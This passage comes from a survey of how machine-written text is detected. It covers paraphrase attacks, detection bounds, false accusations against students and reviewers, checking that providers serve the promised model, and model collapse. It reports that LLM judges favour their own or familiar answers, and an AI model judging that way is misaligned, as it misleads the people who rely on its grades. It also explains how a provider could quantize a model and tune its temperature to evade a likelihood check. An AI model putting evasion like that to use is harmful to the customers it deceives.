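Gao and colleagues explain this by arguing that models exaggerate the style they imitate. They trained a classifier on human text alone to tell ordinary news from Austen's prose, then applied it to machine text. It rated machine-written news as more ordinary than real news, and imitation Austen as more Austen-like than the real thing. A detector that treats ordinary wording as a sign of a machine would therefore work on news, but it would rate real Austen as more likely to be machine-written than the imitation.

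To find the property that reverses most strongly, they represented each text by a list of numbers from inside GPT-2. Let v be the difference between a machine text and a human text in the news data, and u the same difference in the Austen data. They looked for the direction w that makes the sum of

(w · v)(w · u)

over many such pairs as negative as possible. A negative product means that machine text lies on opposite sides of human text in the two settings. They then used this direction to predict how seven detectors' performance would change on imitated text, and the predictions had a correlation of about 0.85 with the actual changes.

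Exaggeration may be only part of the cause. The human texts are classics that the scoring model may have partly memorised, and detectors can mistake memorised text for machine output. Binoculars, for example, classifies the US Constitution as machine-generated. The literary imitations also came from base models, and Kempton and colleagues found that text sampled from these models without truncation can look less machine-like than human text even when it imitates no particular style. The reversal was weaker and less consistent in the blog results, which avoid both problems.

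### Recovering the text before the paraphrase

Rivera Soto and colleagues try to undo the paraphrase before running a detector, a method they call paraphrase inversion. A classifier first checks whether a text looks paraphrased. If it does, they generate 100 guesses at the original wording with a version of Mistral-7B that they trained on pairs of paraphrases and originals. They then run an ordinary detector on the guess whose style differs most from the paraphrase.

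In one example, a paraphrase described a method as good at "separating brain tumours from MR images". The inversion model restored the original's "segmenting" and "MRI scans", the standard terms that a language model would be likely to choose.

The tests used equal numbers of human texts, paraphrases of human texts and paraphrases of machine texts, with only the last group labelled as machine-made. The table shows AUROCs without and with inversion:

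| Detector | Reddit posts | Research abstracts (RAID) | Film reviews (RAID) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 0.77 → 0.89 | 0.92 → 0.98 | 0.91 → 0.96 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.66 → 0.84 | 0.83 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.89 |
| Log-rank | 0.58 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.91 | 0.66 → 0.91 |

Across all seven detectors and three kinds of text, the average rose from 0.70 to 0.82, an absolute gain of about 0.12. The paper's headline gain of 22% is relative.

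Inversion needs training pairs, which are easy to produce with any paraphrasing model. Inversion also worked to some extent on paraphrases by GPT-4, which the inversion model had not seen in training. Recognising paraphrases is the harder requirement. When Rivera Soto and colleagues replaced the classifier with a simpler test based on how much the inversion model changed a text, Binoculars did worse on abstracts with inversion (0.86) than without it (0.92).

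### Searching a provider's stored outputs

In 2023, Krishna and colleagues proposed another defence, which doesn't measure predictability. A company stores everything its model writes, then checks a passage by searching the database for text with a similar meaning, since paraphrasing usually preserves meaning. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this with 1,000 stored machine passages and 1,000 human ones. The search found almost all the machine passages after one round of paraphrasing, but accuracy fell below about 60% after five rounds.

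The search works only for companies that take part, and it requires them to keep their users' conversations, which Sadasivan and colleagues consider a serious privacy risk. A match also doesn't prove who wrote the text first. If someone asks the model to paraphrase a student's essay, the database will contain a close copy, and the student's essay will match it. When Sadasivan and colleagues tried this, the search flagged the human text every time. The same could happen by accident to a student who asks the model for a polished version and then hands in the original.

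### The total variation bound

Sadasivan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every detector. It uses the total variation distance, or TV, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If H(x) is the probability that a human writes text x and M(x) the probability that a machine does,

TV = ½ Σ |M(x) − H(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible texts. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

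Suppose only three texts are possible. Humans write them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a machine writes them with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2. The total variation distance (TV) is half their sum, which is 0.2.

TV is also the largest possible gap between a detector's true and false positive rates. At any threshold, the true positive rate is therefore at most the false positive rate plus TV, and never more than 1. AUROC is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. The area under this upper limit gives Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem:

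AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

For a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. For 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. The limit on the true positive rate is stricter in practice:

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

For some pairs of distributions, no detector can reach the AUROC limit. In the example with three texts, the best possible AUROC is 0.63.

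The theorem doesn't establish how large TV is for real text. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV falls as models improve, because better models imitate people more closely. In support, they report that estimated TV between GPT-2's output and human web text fell as the model's size increased. Mitchell and colleagues were not convinced, because DetectGPT still had a high AUROC on the largest public models of the time. They suggest that training on human preferences may further weaken the link between better models and lower TV, since the goal of that training is no longer to match human text.

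The bound also works in reverse, so a detector's measured performance sets a minimum for TV. In the PNAS study, classifiers trained on a model's rewrites typically caught 99.9% of new ones at a false positive rate of 1%, so TV must have been at least 0.989 for those abstracts and that prompt. Human and machine text therefore overlapped very little, and Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars missed most of the same rewrites because their scores discarded the evidence that distinguished the two.

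### More text and more samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector often has more than one sample. Someone checking a social media account, for example, can read hundreds of posts. If the samples are independent, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of human and model text approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, even if the original distributions differ only slightly. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the distance between the original distributions, so halving that distance can require up to four times as many samples.

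By a standard inequality, about 113 independent samples are always enough to raise the total variation distance from 0.2 to 0.9, and about 16 are enough if it starts at 0.5.

This doesn't contradict the bound. Schnell points out that Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens when the distributions move closer together, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe how to use whatever difference is left.

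In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same kind of source instead of one raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the texts' scores were independent and followed normal curves of equal width, a second text would raise AUROC only to about 0.81, and reaching 0.97 would take about nine texts. Training on pairs may have helped the classifier in some other way.

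The reply is weaker for a single essay, because its sentences share a topic, an author and often a prompt. A second theorem allows for this by dividing the text into independent groups of related sentences. It adds a term to the number of sentences required, which is roughly

(1/TV) Σ (c − 1)ρ,

where c is the number of sentences in a group and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly they depend on each other. This term grows with the text. If a long essay is a single group, then, leaving aside constant factors, the requirement can be met only when ρ is smaller than TV. With a TV of 0.2, the theorem therefore promises little for an essay whose sentences are more than weakly related. Longer essays may still be easier to classify, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

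Samples of human writing also may not be independent draws from one human distribution, because all the posts on an account usually come from one person. If that person writes like a model, more posts will only make the resemblance clearer.

### Diverse writers and false accusations

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, builds an argument on differences between writers. A university doesn't know how each student normally writes, so a detector has to work for all of them at once. Suppose a share s of students write in a way that lies within a TV of δ from the machine's output. A detector that catches a share b of machine texts must flag each of these students' own texts at a rate of at least b − δ, because TV limits the gap between the two rates. The average false positive rate over all students is then at least

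s × (b − δ).

In Garland's example, s is 10%, δ is 0.05 and the detector catches 80% of machine texts. The false positive rate is then at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5%, which is about 750 false accusations per 10,000 human-written essays. A better detector can't get below this bound at the same catch rate if it looks only at a single text.

The mathematics is correct, but the size of the problem depends on s and δ, and nobody has measured either. Garland suggests that s is between 5 and 20% at diverse universities, based partly on the many false positives on TOEFL essays in Liang and colleagues' study. But the false positives fell sharply after ChatGPT changed the essays' vocabulary, which suggests that the detectors were reacting to simple words rather than to something all machine text shares.

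A bigger problem with Garland's case for a small δ is that it assumes individual students in the overlapping group are at least as close to the machine as human writing as a whole, which does not follow. Suppose one student always writes "show", another always writes "reveal", and a model uses each word half the time. Pooled, the students match the model exactly, with a TV of 0, but each student alone has a TV of 0.5 from it. Garland notes in an appendix that the pooled distance can't exceed the average individual distance, and that a small pooled distance doesn't make every student close to the machine.

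Measured false positive rates give an upper bound on s. *NormDetect* (2026) reports that Fast-DetectGPT caught 60.3% of machine-generated web text while flagging 21 of 7,521 human documents (0.28%). If δ is 0.05, Garland's formula implies that at most about 0.5% of the human sources in that collection are that close to the machine.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Binoculars and an open version of Pangram on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. The two detectors overlapped on 5,278 flagged pages, slightly fewer than the 5,422 expected by chance. If many of the writers produced text close to machine output, two effective detectors should both tend to flag it, and the overlap should be well above chance. Most of these false positives therefore seem to come from weaknesses specific to each detector.

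Results on web pages may not apply to student essays, because a particular assignment could make human and machine writing more alike. The closest evidence on students comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which found that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, had very low false positive rates on essays written before ChatGPT. Each applicant submits several essays, though, so the chance that an applicant would have at least one essay falsely flagged was higher.

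Even when a detector has a low false positive rate, most of its flags can be wrong if few of the texts are machine-made. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of machine essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are machine-made, it flags 95 of them along with 495 human essays, so only 16% of its flags are correct. If half the essays are machine-made, 95% of its flags are correct.

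Garland advises universities to test a detector before using it, which they can do without knowing s or δ. They should run it on essays they know humans wrote, separately for each kind of assignment and each group of students, and count the false positives.

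## Checking AI outputs, model judges and human reviewers

A university usually sees only the finished essay, but people who oversee AI systems often have more information. The company running a model may have the model, the prompt and even the random numbers used to generate an answer. How much someone can infer about a text's origin from a reconstruction score depends heavily on this extra information.

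### Replaying an answer with the same seed

Many customers use a language model through another company's servers. That company can save money by quantizing the model (storing its numbers with fewer bits), but software bugs can also change the output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the most likely tokens out of answers, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

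The Token-DiFR method checks whether a logged answer is what the promised model would have produced with the promised settings. It relies on the random seed, a number from which a program computes all its "random" choices, so the same seed always gives the same choices.

Many servers pick tokens with Gumbel-Max sampling. The server gives every candidate token a random number, multiplies that number by the temperature, adds the result to the token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. Over many draws, this picks each token at the rate set by the model's probabilities. A verifier who knows the seed can compute the same random numbers and find the token that should have been picked.

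Take the toy model's predictions after "The dog ate the", with a temperature of 1 and invented random numbers:

| Candidate | Log-probability | Random number from the seed | Total | Gap to the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| food | −0.51 | 0.20 | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| bone | −1.39 | 1.10 | −0.29 | 0 |
| cake | −2.30 | −0.40 | −2.70 | 2.42 |
| violin | −3.00 | 0.90 | −2.10 | 1.81 |

The gap is the Token-DiFR score. If the log contains "bone", the score is 0. "Violin" scores 1.81, which is strong evidence that something else produced the token. "Food" is also the wrong token, but its gap is so small that rounding could explain it. Computers round after each addition, so different chips, or the same chip under a different load, can give slightly different probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different outputs, even though the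 model always chose its top token.

The verifier therefore allows some mismatch. It feeds the prompt and the logged answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass, caps extreme gaps and averages the scores over many tokens. It then compares this average with averages from runs known to be honest.

In tests on three open models, over 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. Token-DiFR detected quantization to 4 bits within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 at a false positive rate of 1%. Detecting a wrong seed took 100 to 500 tokens, and detecting that only the model's intermediate results were stored at lower precision took 1,000 to 5,000. With such minor changes, more than 95% of the tokens often still match, so most tokens provide no evidence of the change.

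Differences in hardware can hide small faults. When the honest runs of the model Qwen3-30B-A3B came from several kinds of chip, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It could detect this change when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

### Why this is easier than judging an anonymous text

Karvonen and colleagues also tried a plain likelihood score, the average surprise of the logged tokens. It needed 5 to 10 times as many tokens to detect some faults, such as quantization. A provider could also evade it easily by quantizing the model and then adjusting the temperature until the average surprise matched the original model's, which brought detection down to near chance.

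Many different texts have the same average surprise, but the seed allows only one token, or occasionally two or three, at each position. In the toy example, a second independent draw from the same model would match the first only 43.5% of the time (0.60² + 0.25² + 0.10² + 0.05²). A person who wrote very predictable prose would pass a likelihood threshold but have almost no chance of matching 98% of several hundred seeded choices. Human-written text would match only if it had almost no uncertainty, as in a list of consecutive numbers.

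The verifier also avoids most of the problems of detecting anonymous text. It has the prompt, so it avoids the capybara problem, in which model output looks improbable because the detector can't see the unusual prompt behind it. It also has the source model, so it needs no surrogate. It compares the answer with honest runs of one known system instead of with everything people might write, and it can collect more tokens if the result is unclear.

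Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models. It also requires the provider's sampling procedure and seeds. At a temperature of zero the seed doesn't matter, so a customer can check an open model without the provider's help, but a dishonest provider could run the model honestly at that setting and cheat at others. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them.

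A variant called Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization from 2 tokens. The provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal activations, and the verifier compares it with its own. A match shows that the provider ran the right model over the text, but not that the model generated it. A provider could write any text, run the model over it and send a matching record. Karvonen and colleagues describe such records as proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity".

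### Comparing samples when there is no seed

An auditor without the seed can still ask whether two sources produce the same range of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sample answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the provider. They measure the similarity of two answers by the number of positions at which the tokens agree, and calculate

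similarity within the trusted sample + similarity within the provider's sample − 2 × similarity between the samples.

If two trusted answers agree at 12 positions on average, two of the provider's answers also agree at 12, and a trusted answer and a provider's answer agree at 9, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. If both sources were the same, the result would be close to zero. To find out how large a result chance can produce, the auditor repeats the calculation on pairs of samples that both come from the trusted copy.

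In simulations with 25 prompts, about 10 answers per prompt and at most 50 tokens per answer, the test detected a median of 77.4% of alterations, including quantization and watermarks, at a 5% false alarm rate. Each test used up to 12,500 tokens from the provider. The test also detected further training on only 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

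Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. At a 5% false alarm rate, chance would account for only one or two of these. Some services differed more from the original than an entirely different model would have.

Later projects adapt the idea to other situations. *AgentProv* (2026) tests AI agents by comparing how often they choose each tool in standard tasks. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) sorts a provider's answers into predefined categories and compares the counts with a trusted model's probabilities.

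When a model's weights are secret, the verifier can't run its own copy, so *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses cryptography instead. The provider publishes a digital fingerprint of its model and commits to a record of the scores behind each token. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, receives an answer, then reveals its identity and demands proof that the fingerprinted model produced the answer.

### Predictability and the model as judge

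Developers often use a language model to grade other models' answers. The judge typically compares two answers to a question and picks the better one, and its choices may determine a model's ranking or training data. The grade may be influenced by which answer would be easier for the judge to write, even though it isn't meant to measure that.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared eight models' verdicts with human ones, using a public collection of 33,000 conversations. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest self-preference in the study. Three of the eight models undervalued their own answers.

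To look for a cause, Wataoka and colleagues measured the perplexity of both answers under the judge, which they could do only for the six open models. Five of the six favoured the less surprising answer, and four did so more strongly than human raters. For most of these judges, it made little difference whether the less surprising answer was their own. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that the judges favour familiar text, and that a model's own text is the most familiar to it.

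The judge reads both answers and then gives its verdict by predicting the next token, such as "A" or "B". It doesn't calculate perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that surprising text often comes from areas that the judge saw little of in training and doesn't fully understand. An unusual but correct answer could then lose to a conventional one. Training a new model on such verdicts may push it towards the judge's usual phrasing.

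### What controls for quality change

A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested judges on tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified because their answers were better.

That leaves the cases in which a judge votes for its own wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that these cases mostly involve questions that are hard for the judge, so it may be guessing. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the competing answer unchanged. They count only the difference between the two votes as self-preference.

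On a reading comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 35.3%. Subtracting its votes for other models' wrong answers left 6.5 points. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the same subtraction reduced the figure from 33.5% to −7.6 points, meaning it favoured other models' wrong answers. Gemma 2 9B still showed a clear self-preference of 22.9 points on open-ended questions. Across 16 models and nine datasets, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

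This control doesn't rule out a preference for predictable text. If a judge favours predictable answers regardless of who wrote them, the replacement answers benefit too, and the subtraction removes that part of the effect. The method isolates what is special about the judge's own answers, but Wataoka and colleagues argue that their predictability may be the only thing special about them.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured predictability directly. They used four families of open models as both judges and contestants, with 9,312 verdicts in total. No judge graded its own answers, but some graded answers by another model from the same family. The table shows the average share of support that each family's answers received:

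| Family of the answer | From its own family's judge | From the other three judges | Difference, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

(The differences come from unrounded values.) Comparing different judges' support for the same family's answers removes the effect of answer quality, and by this measure Qwen and Yi have the same bias. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gives Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none, because all the judges rated Qwen's answers as strong and Yi's as weak.

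Answers from the judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for other answers, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%. In a statistical model that already controlled for answer quality and length, adding predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. Adding human verdicts on a subset of the answers did not reduce it.

Awuni and colleagues don't interpret the 61% as the share that predictability causes. Something else could raise both an answer's predictability and the judge's rating of it, and they measured only the first 400 characters of each answer. An experiment that changed predictability while holding quality fixed would be a better test.

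Two other studies suggest that predictability only partly explains judges' preferences. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own answers with other answers of similarly low perplexity, using a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks but 1.03 for health questions. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, and the judge favoured English answers over Chinese ones even at equal perplexity.

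The bias is better established than its remedies. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that letting judges reason at length before giving a verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found limited evidence of this once they applied their control. Awuni and colleagues recommend balancing the model families on a panel of judges and recording how predictable each answer is to each judge. They also recommend showing every pair in both orders, because 55.4% of the judges' verdicts changed when the order was reversed.

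### Machine text in place of human judgement

One way to avoid these biases is to ask people instead, but crowd workers who label data and researchers who review papers can hand the task to a chatbot. The overseer then counts a model's judgement as a human one, and that judgement may reflect the same preference for familiar text.

Labels are almost impossible to check by their wording, because a worker's answer such as "A is better" gives a detector too little text to score. Even a written reason may be too short. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested commercial detectors on product reviews of under 50 words. GPTZero missed 12% of the reviews written by Claude Opus 4 and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones. Pangram missed 1.5% and wrongly flagged 1.9%.

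In late 2025, Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that some reviews of his submission to ICLR, a large AI conference, were AI-generated. He asked for help on social media, and the developers of the detector Pangram responded (Plagiarism Today, *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, 2025). Pangram classified 15,899 of the conference's reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a control, the company ran the detector on reviews from 2022, and it mistook no human review for a fully AI-generated one.

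Pangram, like leading commercial detectors generally, is a trained classifier. Nakajima and Mizuno say commercial tools commonly use a single classifier trained on text from many models. We can therefore learn little about reconstruction-based detectors from the results of conference screening. Conferences using those detectors would face the same decisions with weaker evidence.

### An overall share and a single accusation

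Suppose a conference receives 10,000 reviews and machines wrote 2,000 of them. The organisers use a detector with a true positive rate of 4.3%, the median for Fast-DetectGPT on the rewritten PNAS abstracts, and a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-written | 86 | 1,914 | 2,000 |
| Human-written | 80 | 7,920 | 8,000 |
| All | 166 | 9,834 | 10,000 |

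Of the detector's 166 flags, 86 are correct, a precision of 52%. Accusing every flagged reviewer would be wrong almost half the time. The absence of a flag is even less informative, since machines wrote 19.5% of the unflagged reviews, compared with 20% of all reviews.

The same poor detector can still estimate the overall share, provided that the organisers know both error rates:

share = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

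Here the estimate is (1.66% − 1%) / (4.3% − 1%), or 20%. The errors largely cancel over thousands of reviews, but not for a single reviewer. Even the estimate is unreliable with such a weak detector. If the false positive rate were 1.3% instead of 1%, the estimate would be 12%. Random variation in the number of flags adds a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

A better detector, with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, would give the organisers 1,900 correct flags and 8 wrong ones. A small error in either rate would barely change the estimated share, but eight people would still be falsely accused.

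If the 15,899 ICLR reviews flagged as fully AI-generated are 21% of the total, there were about 76,000 reviews, of which about 60,000 were not flagged. On PNAS abstracts, Pangram's false positive rate was 0.02%, with a 95% confidence interval that reached 0.11%. If those rates applied to reviews, between about 12 and 66 of the flags would be wrong, which would change the 21% by less than 0.1 percentage points. Missed AI-generated text could distort the estimate more, since Pangram's miss rate varied widely between models.

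Even when a detector correctly flags a review as model-written, it doesn't show whether a person judged the paper. One reviewer might read the paper carefully, take notes and ask a chatbot to turn them into prose, while another might upload the paper and copy the chatbot's answer. The wording of both reviews could look equally machine-made.

### Screening position papers at NeurIPS

NeurIPS (2026), another leading AI conference, used Pangram to reject submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The track's policy allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. The chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4% of submissions) without review and asked for evidence that another 123 complied with the policy.

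Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags each window to which it gives a probability above 0.75 of containing AI-generated text. The paper's score is the percentage of flagged windows. With these settings, 28.2% of submissions scored 100%. A high score doesn't mean a machine wrote all the words, because a window may mix human and machine text.

The chairs therefore switched to windows of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The change also made the test less likely to flag generated papers. Of ten papers that the chairs had ChatGPT write in full, only seven still reached 90%.

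They also tested how the detector, Pangram, responds to 12 kinds of AI assistance from GPT-5.5, using passages from ten papers published before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses but none of the permitted ones, such as proofreading and light copy-editing. It never flagged a passage in which AI had written 20% or less. These tests address the policy more directly than a general accuracy figure does, though they cover only ten passages and one model.

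The final decisions combined the new scores with other information:

| Score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 90% | None | 77 | Rejected |
| At least 80% | An author had another rejected paper, or several solo papers including one above 80% | 79 | Rejected |
| At least 50% | The authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected |
| 80 to 90% | None | 123 | Asked for evidence |

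The second rule can spread a mistake, because a false flag on one paper counts against its authors' other papers. The third rule is harsh on authors whose writing the detector misjudges, because at a score of 60% it would reject an author who truthfully reported using no AI but not one who admitted using it.

The main protection against such errors was a control group of 159 papers published in 2022 at FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing. None scored 50% or more, even with the original windows. With no cases in 159 papers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.9%, or about 18 papers in a track of this size if people had written them all. The real number is probably much lower, since most of the rejections required scores of at least 80% with the stricter windows.

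One rejected author objected that the scores were uncalibrated and ran Pangram on papers by the track's own chairs. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, these papers scored between 24% and 69%. The result shows that a middling score establishes little without other evidence. It doesn't prove that the detector gave false positives, because outsiders don't know how the chairs wrote those papers.

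NeurIPS asked the 123 authors for an online version history showing the paper before and after AI edits, with an analysis of what the AI had changed. Such a record can show where the ideas came from, which a detector can't infer from the final wording. The chairs expect such records to become standard, although requiring them puts the burden of proof on authors, including those who never expected to need their drafts.

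### Policy caps

Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions first set a policy cap, the highest false positive rate (or, for some purposes, miss rate) they can tolerate. The institution then adjusts each detector's threshold until the detector meets the cap on human texts, and compares how many machine texts the detectors miss. This avoids comparing raw scores, which mean different things across products. Even for Pangram alone, the threshold that best separated human from machine text ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels.

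Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and one open detector on 1,992 human passages and matching texts from four models from 2024 and 2025. When false positives were capped at 0.5%, only Pangram met the cap and still caught nearly all the machine texts. GPTZero's false positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold they tried between 0.1 and 0.9, so changing the threshold within that range could not bring it under the cap. The open detector, a RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 text, flagged about 90% of human passages even at a threshold of 0.9, so a trained classifier is not necessarily a good detector.

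With false positives capped at 0.01%, Pangram missed only about 1% of the texts from most models. But the sample had only 1,992 human passages, so meeting the cap just means that none of them were wrongly flagged as AI-generated. The true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.15%.

A conference can set its own cap on the false positive rate based on how many false accusations it will accept. With 8,000 human-written reviews, a cap of 0.5% allows 40 false accusations. To expect no more than one, the conference needs a cap of 0.0125%. Confirming with 95% confidence that a detector meets that cap would take about 24,000 human-written reviews with no false flags.

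The cap on false positives holds only for writers like those in the test set, which may leave out people writing in a second language. A detector can also stay below the cap while missing most text from a new model, which is one reason Jabarian and Imas recommend regular public audits, similar to stress tests for banks.

### Disputed flags

Most writers who dispute a flag can't prove their case from the text. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a ghostwriter, Sally McGraw, who says she wrote a sample herself that several detectors flagged as AI. The client told NPR that the flags were not the deciding factor, but McGraw believes she lost a larger contract because of them. She now avoids dashes and sometimes leaves out commas to make her writing look human.

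A clearer case is a passage from the science writer Janelle Shane's 2019 book, which predates ChatGPT. When she tested it in late 2022, a detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written it. If the detector measured predictability, it may have flagged the passage because its model had memorised it, as happens when Binoculars flags the US Constitution. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that an unpublished draft like McGraw's wouldn't have this problem but could still be flagged for its style.

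Asking a second detector may not settle a dispute. NPR cites a June 2026 study that ran four detectors on 160 academic papers and found that they sometimes gave very different results for the same text. Pangram, the most accurate, detected AI use in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and machine writing, and in 37 of 40 machine texts that a person had rewritten. These figures measure how much machine text it catches, so they don't help someone who denies using AI.

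Similar doubts arose in October 2026, after a writer publicly accused the winner of the Caine Prize, an award for African short stories, of using a language model. Emily (2026) responded with *Pangram is not an oracle*, an essay on what a detection tool's accuracy figures mean for its result on a particular text.

Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that detectors might help overwhelmed editors if someone checks the findings, but that submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". An editor can decline a story without deciding who wrote it, so a weak signal may be enough to justify a closer look. A conference that rejects a paper for breaking its rules makes a claim about the authors, so it needs evidence of how they wrote the paper.

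## Training data: removing machine text and finding leaked benchmarks

Companies that train language models collect far more text than anyone could check by hand. Some of it was written by earlier models, which can make a new model worse. The text may also include questions from benchmarks, the fixed tests used to compare models, and training on these can make a new model look better than it is. Researchers call both problems contamination. Many methods for finding either kind of text measure how predictable it is to a model, so a method meant to find one kind can flag the other by mistake.

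### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline that occurs when successive generations of models train on the output of earlier ones. Rare wording disappears first. If a word makes up one token in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 tokens misses it 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample has no evidence that the word exists. Each model also makes its own errors, which the next one learns.

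Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, simulated this with two small open models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They trained each model further on passages from Wikipedia, then gave it the first half of every passage and had it write the second. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the results, and the cycle ran nine times. The table shows perplexity on real Wikipedia text before and after:

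| How the models picked tokens | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the top token | 29.3 → 82.7 | 13.4 → 90.2 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 29.2 → 44.6 | 13.4 → 23.7 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 29.3 → 48.4 | 13.4 → 19.0 |
| Full distribution | 29.3 → 58.6 | 13.4 → 14.8 |

Every setting did some damage, but the amount varied widely. At a temperature of 0.9, the variety of wording in both models' output fell by about 70%.

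The sampling method also affects whether a likelihood filter could catch the degraded text. In a version of the experiment that mixed in some human text, GPT-2's top-k output drifted towards lower perplexity, as measured by the model trained on human text. Output sampled from the full distribution drifted towards higher perplexity and became long-winded and incoherent. A filter that removes predictable text would catch more of the top-k output with each generation, but less of the full-distribution output.

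### Reweighting a corpus with a detector

Drayson and colleagues then tested a remedy for the realistic case in which nobody has labelled the training texts as human or machine-made. Their detector is a classifier built on ModernBERT, a small language model, and trained on labelled text from 27 generators. Its AUROC was 0.986 on familiar kinds of text and 0.943 on unfamiliar subjects with GPT-4 as the generator.

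The method doesn't delete anything outright. If q is the detector's estimate that a text is machine-made, the text's chance of selection is proportional to

(1 − q)^b,

where b is at least 1 and corrects for the detector's tendency to call too much text machine-made. With b = 1, a text with q = 0.2 is 8 times as likely to be selected as one with q = 0.9. With b = 2, it is 64 times as likely. The program draws one and a half times as many texts as the pool contains, and can pick the same text up to ten times.

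This gave a lower final perplexity than training on the whole pool in all 12 combinations of model, sampling method and data mixture. The reduction was 25.7% for GPT-2 with full sampling and an equal mix of human and machine text, but only 1.5 to 7.4% in the other 11 cases. With the equal mix, the method even did better than training on the human text alone, which is what a perfect filter would leave.

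Drayson and colleagues conclude that well-chosen machine text can be useful, but longer training may explain part of the gain. As they describe the procedure, resampling gave each model 50% more training examples than the whole pool and three times as many as the human text alone. The experiments also used models with at most 360 million parameters and did not train any of them from scratch. Because the detector was a trained classifier, the results don't show that a likelihood score would work as well.

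Adding human data may be a more important safeguard than filtering. Drayson and colleagues cite earlier work on image generators in which adding enough human data to every generation's training set prevented collapse.

### What a likelihood filter would remove by mistake

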